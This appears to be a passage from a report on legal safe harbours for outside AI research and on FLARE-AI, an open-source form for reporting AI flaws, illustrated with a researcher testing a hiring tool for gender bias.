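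More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbour, according to Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research. OpenAI extended its existing legal protection to some academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, though the scope remained unclear. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but looking for bias may not qualify. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop where Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council argued that the law needs to cover bias and discrimination explicitly.

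HackerOne (2026), which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers who face third-party claims. HackerOne says a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, or remove the protection afterwards.

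This would help the researcher only if the vendor opted in and included the screening product in its programme. HackerOne says the covered research includes tests of model behaviour and unintended outputs. Those tests could cover bias, but HackerOne does not mention it. The listed promises do not include keeping accounts open. The safe harbour also covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so the vendor could not give permission on behalf of the company that made the underlying model.

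Frontier developers have generally kept more control over outside testing, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. OpenAI selects the members of its own network of testers and decides who gets which work. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish security flaws but asks to coordinate the timing. Neither arrangement helps someone who wants to test a hiring product for bias without the vendor's invitation. A statute could protect that person regardless of what the vendor had promised. It would also be the only reliable protection against a criminal charge, because a company's safe harbour covers only civil claims.

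### Reporting the flaw through FLARE-AI

A researcher who finds a gap must decide whom to tell, because the fault might lie in the vendor's prompt or in a model that dozens of other vendors use. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that their forms had between 7 and 53 questions. Only three of the systems allowed anonymous reports. Companies rarely passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw, and many programmes that pay for reports of flaws exclude bias.

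FLARE-AI is an open-source form meant to replace several reports with one. The user first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the user answers yes to the third question, the form stops and directs them to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The first two answers determine which further questions appear. Only six fields are required, but a user can fill in up to 30.

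In the hiring example, no real applicant took part in the test and there is no obvious attacker, so the flaw would count as a hazard on the form, meaning a condition that could lead to harm. The researcher could add the pass rates, the steps to repeat the test and the plan for publication. The form also has separate ratings for harm to individuals and to society. These are useful because a 5-point gap barely changes one applicant's chances but could keep thousands of women from getting an interview if many employers use the product.

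The user can download the finished report without FLARE-AI storing a copy, or send it to recipients chosen from a list of AI developers, security agencies and incident databases. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the system the user names. It produces the report in a standard machine-readable format that recipients can load into their own systems. The researcher may still have to contact a small hiring vendor directly, and FLARE-AI does not prepare reports in the formats that regulators require.

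Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues showed early versions of the FLARE-AI form to 49 experts from 32 organisations. Security researchers also tried the form on real flaws they had already found. People who report flaws wanted fewer questions, while people who receive reports wanted more detail, so most fields are optional and appear only when relevant. The trials revealed confusing terms, a missing "unknown" option for people who could not identify the model, and no space to explain uploaded files. The team fixed all three problems. They have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads people to report more flaws or companies to fix them sooner.
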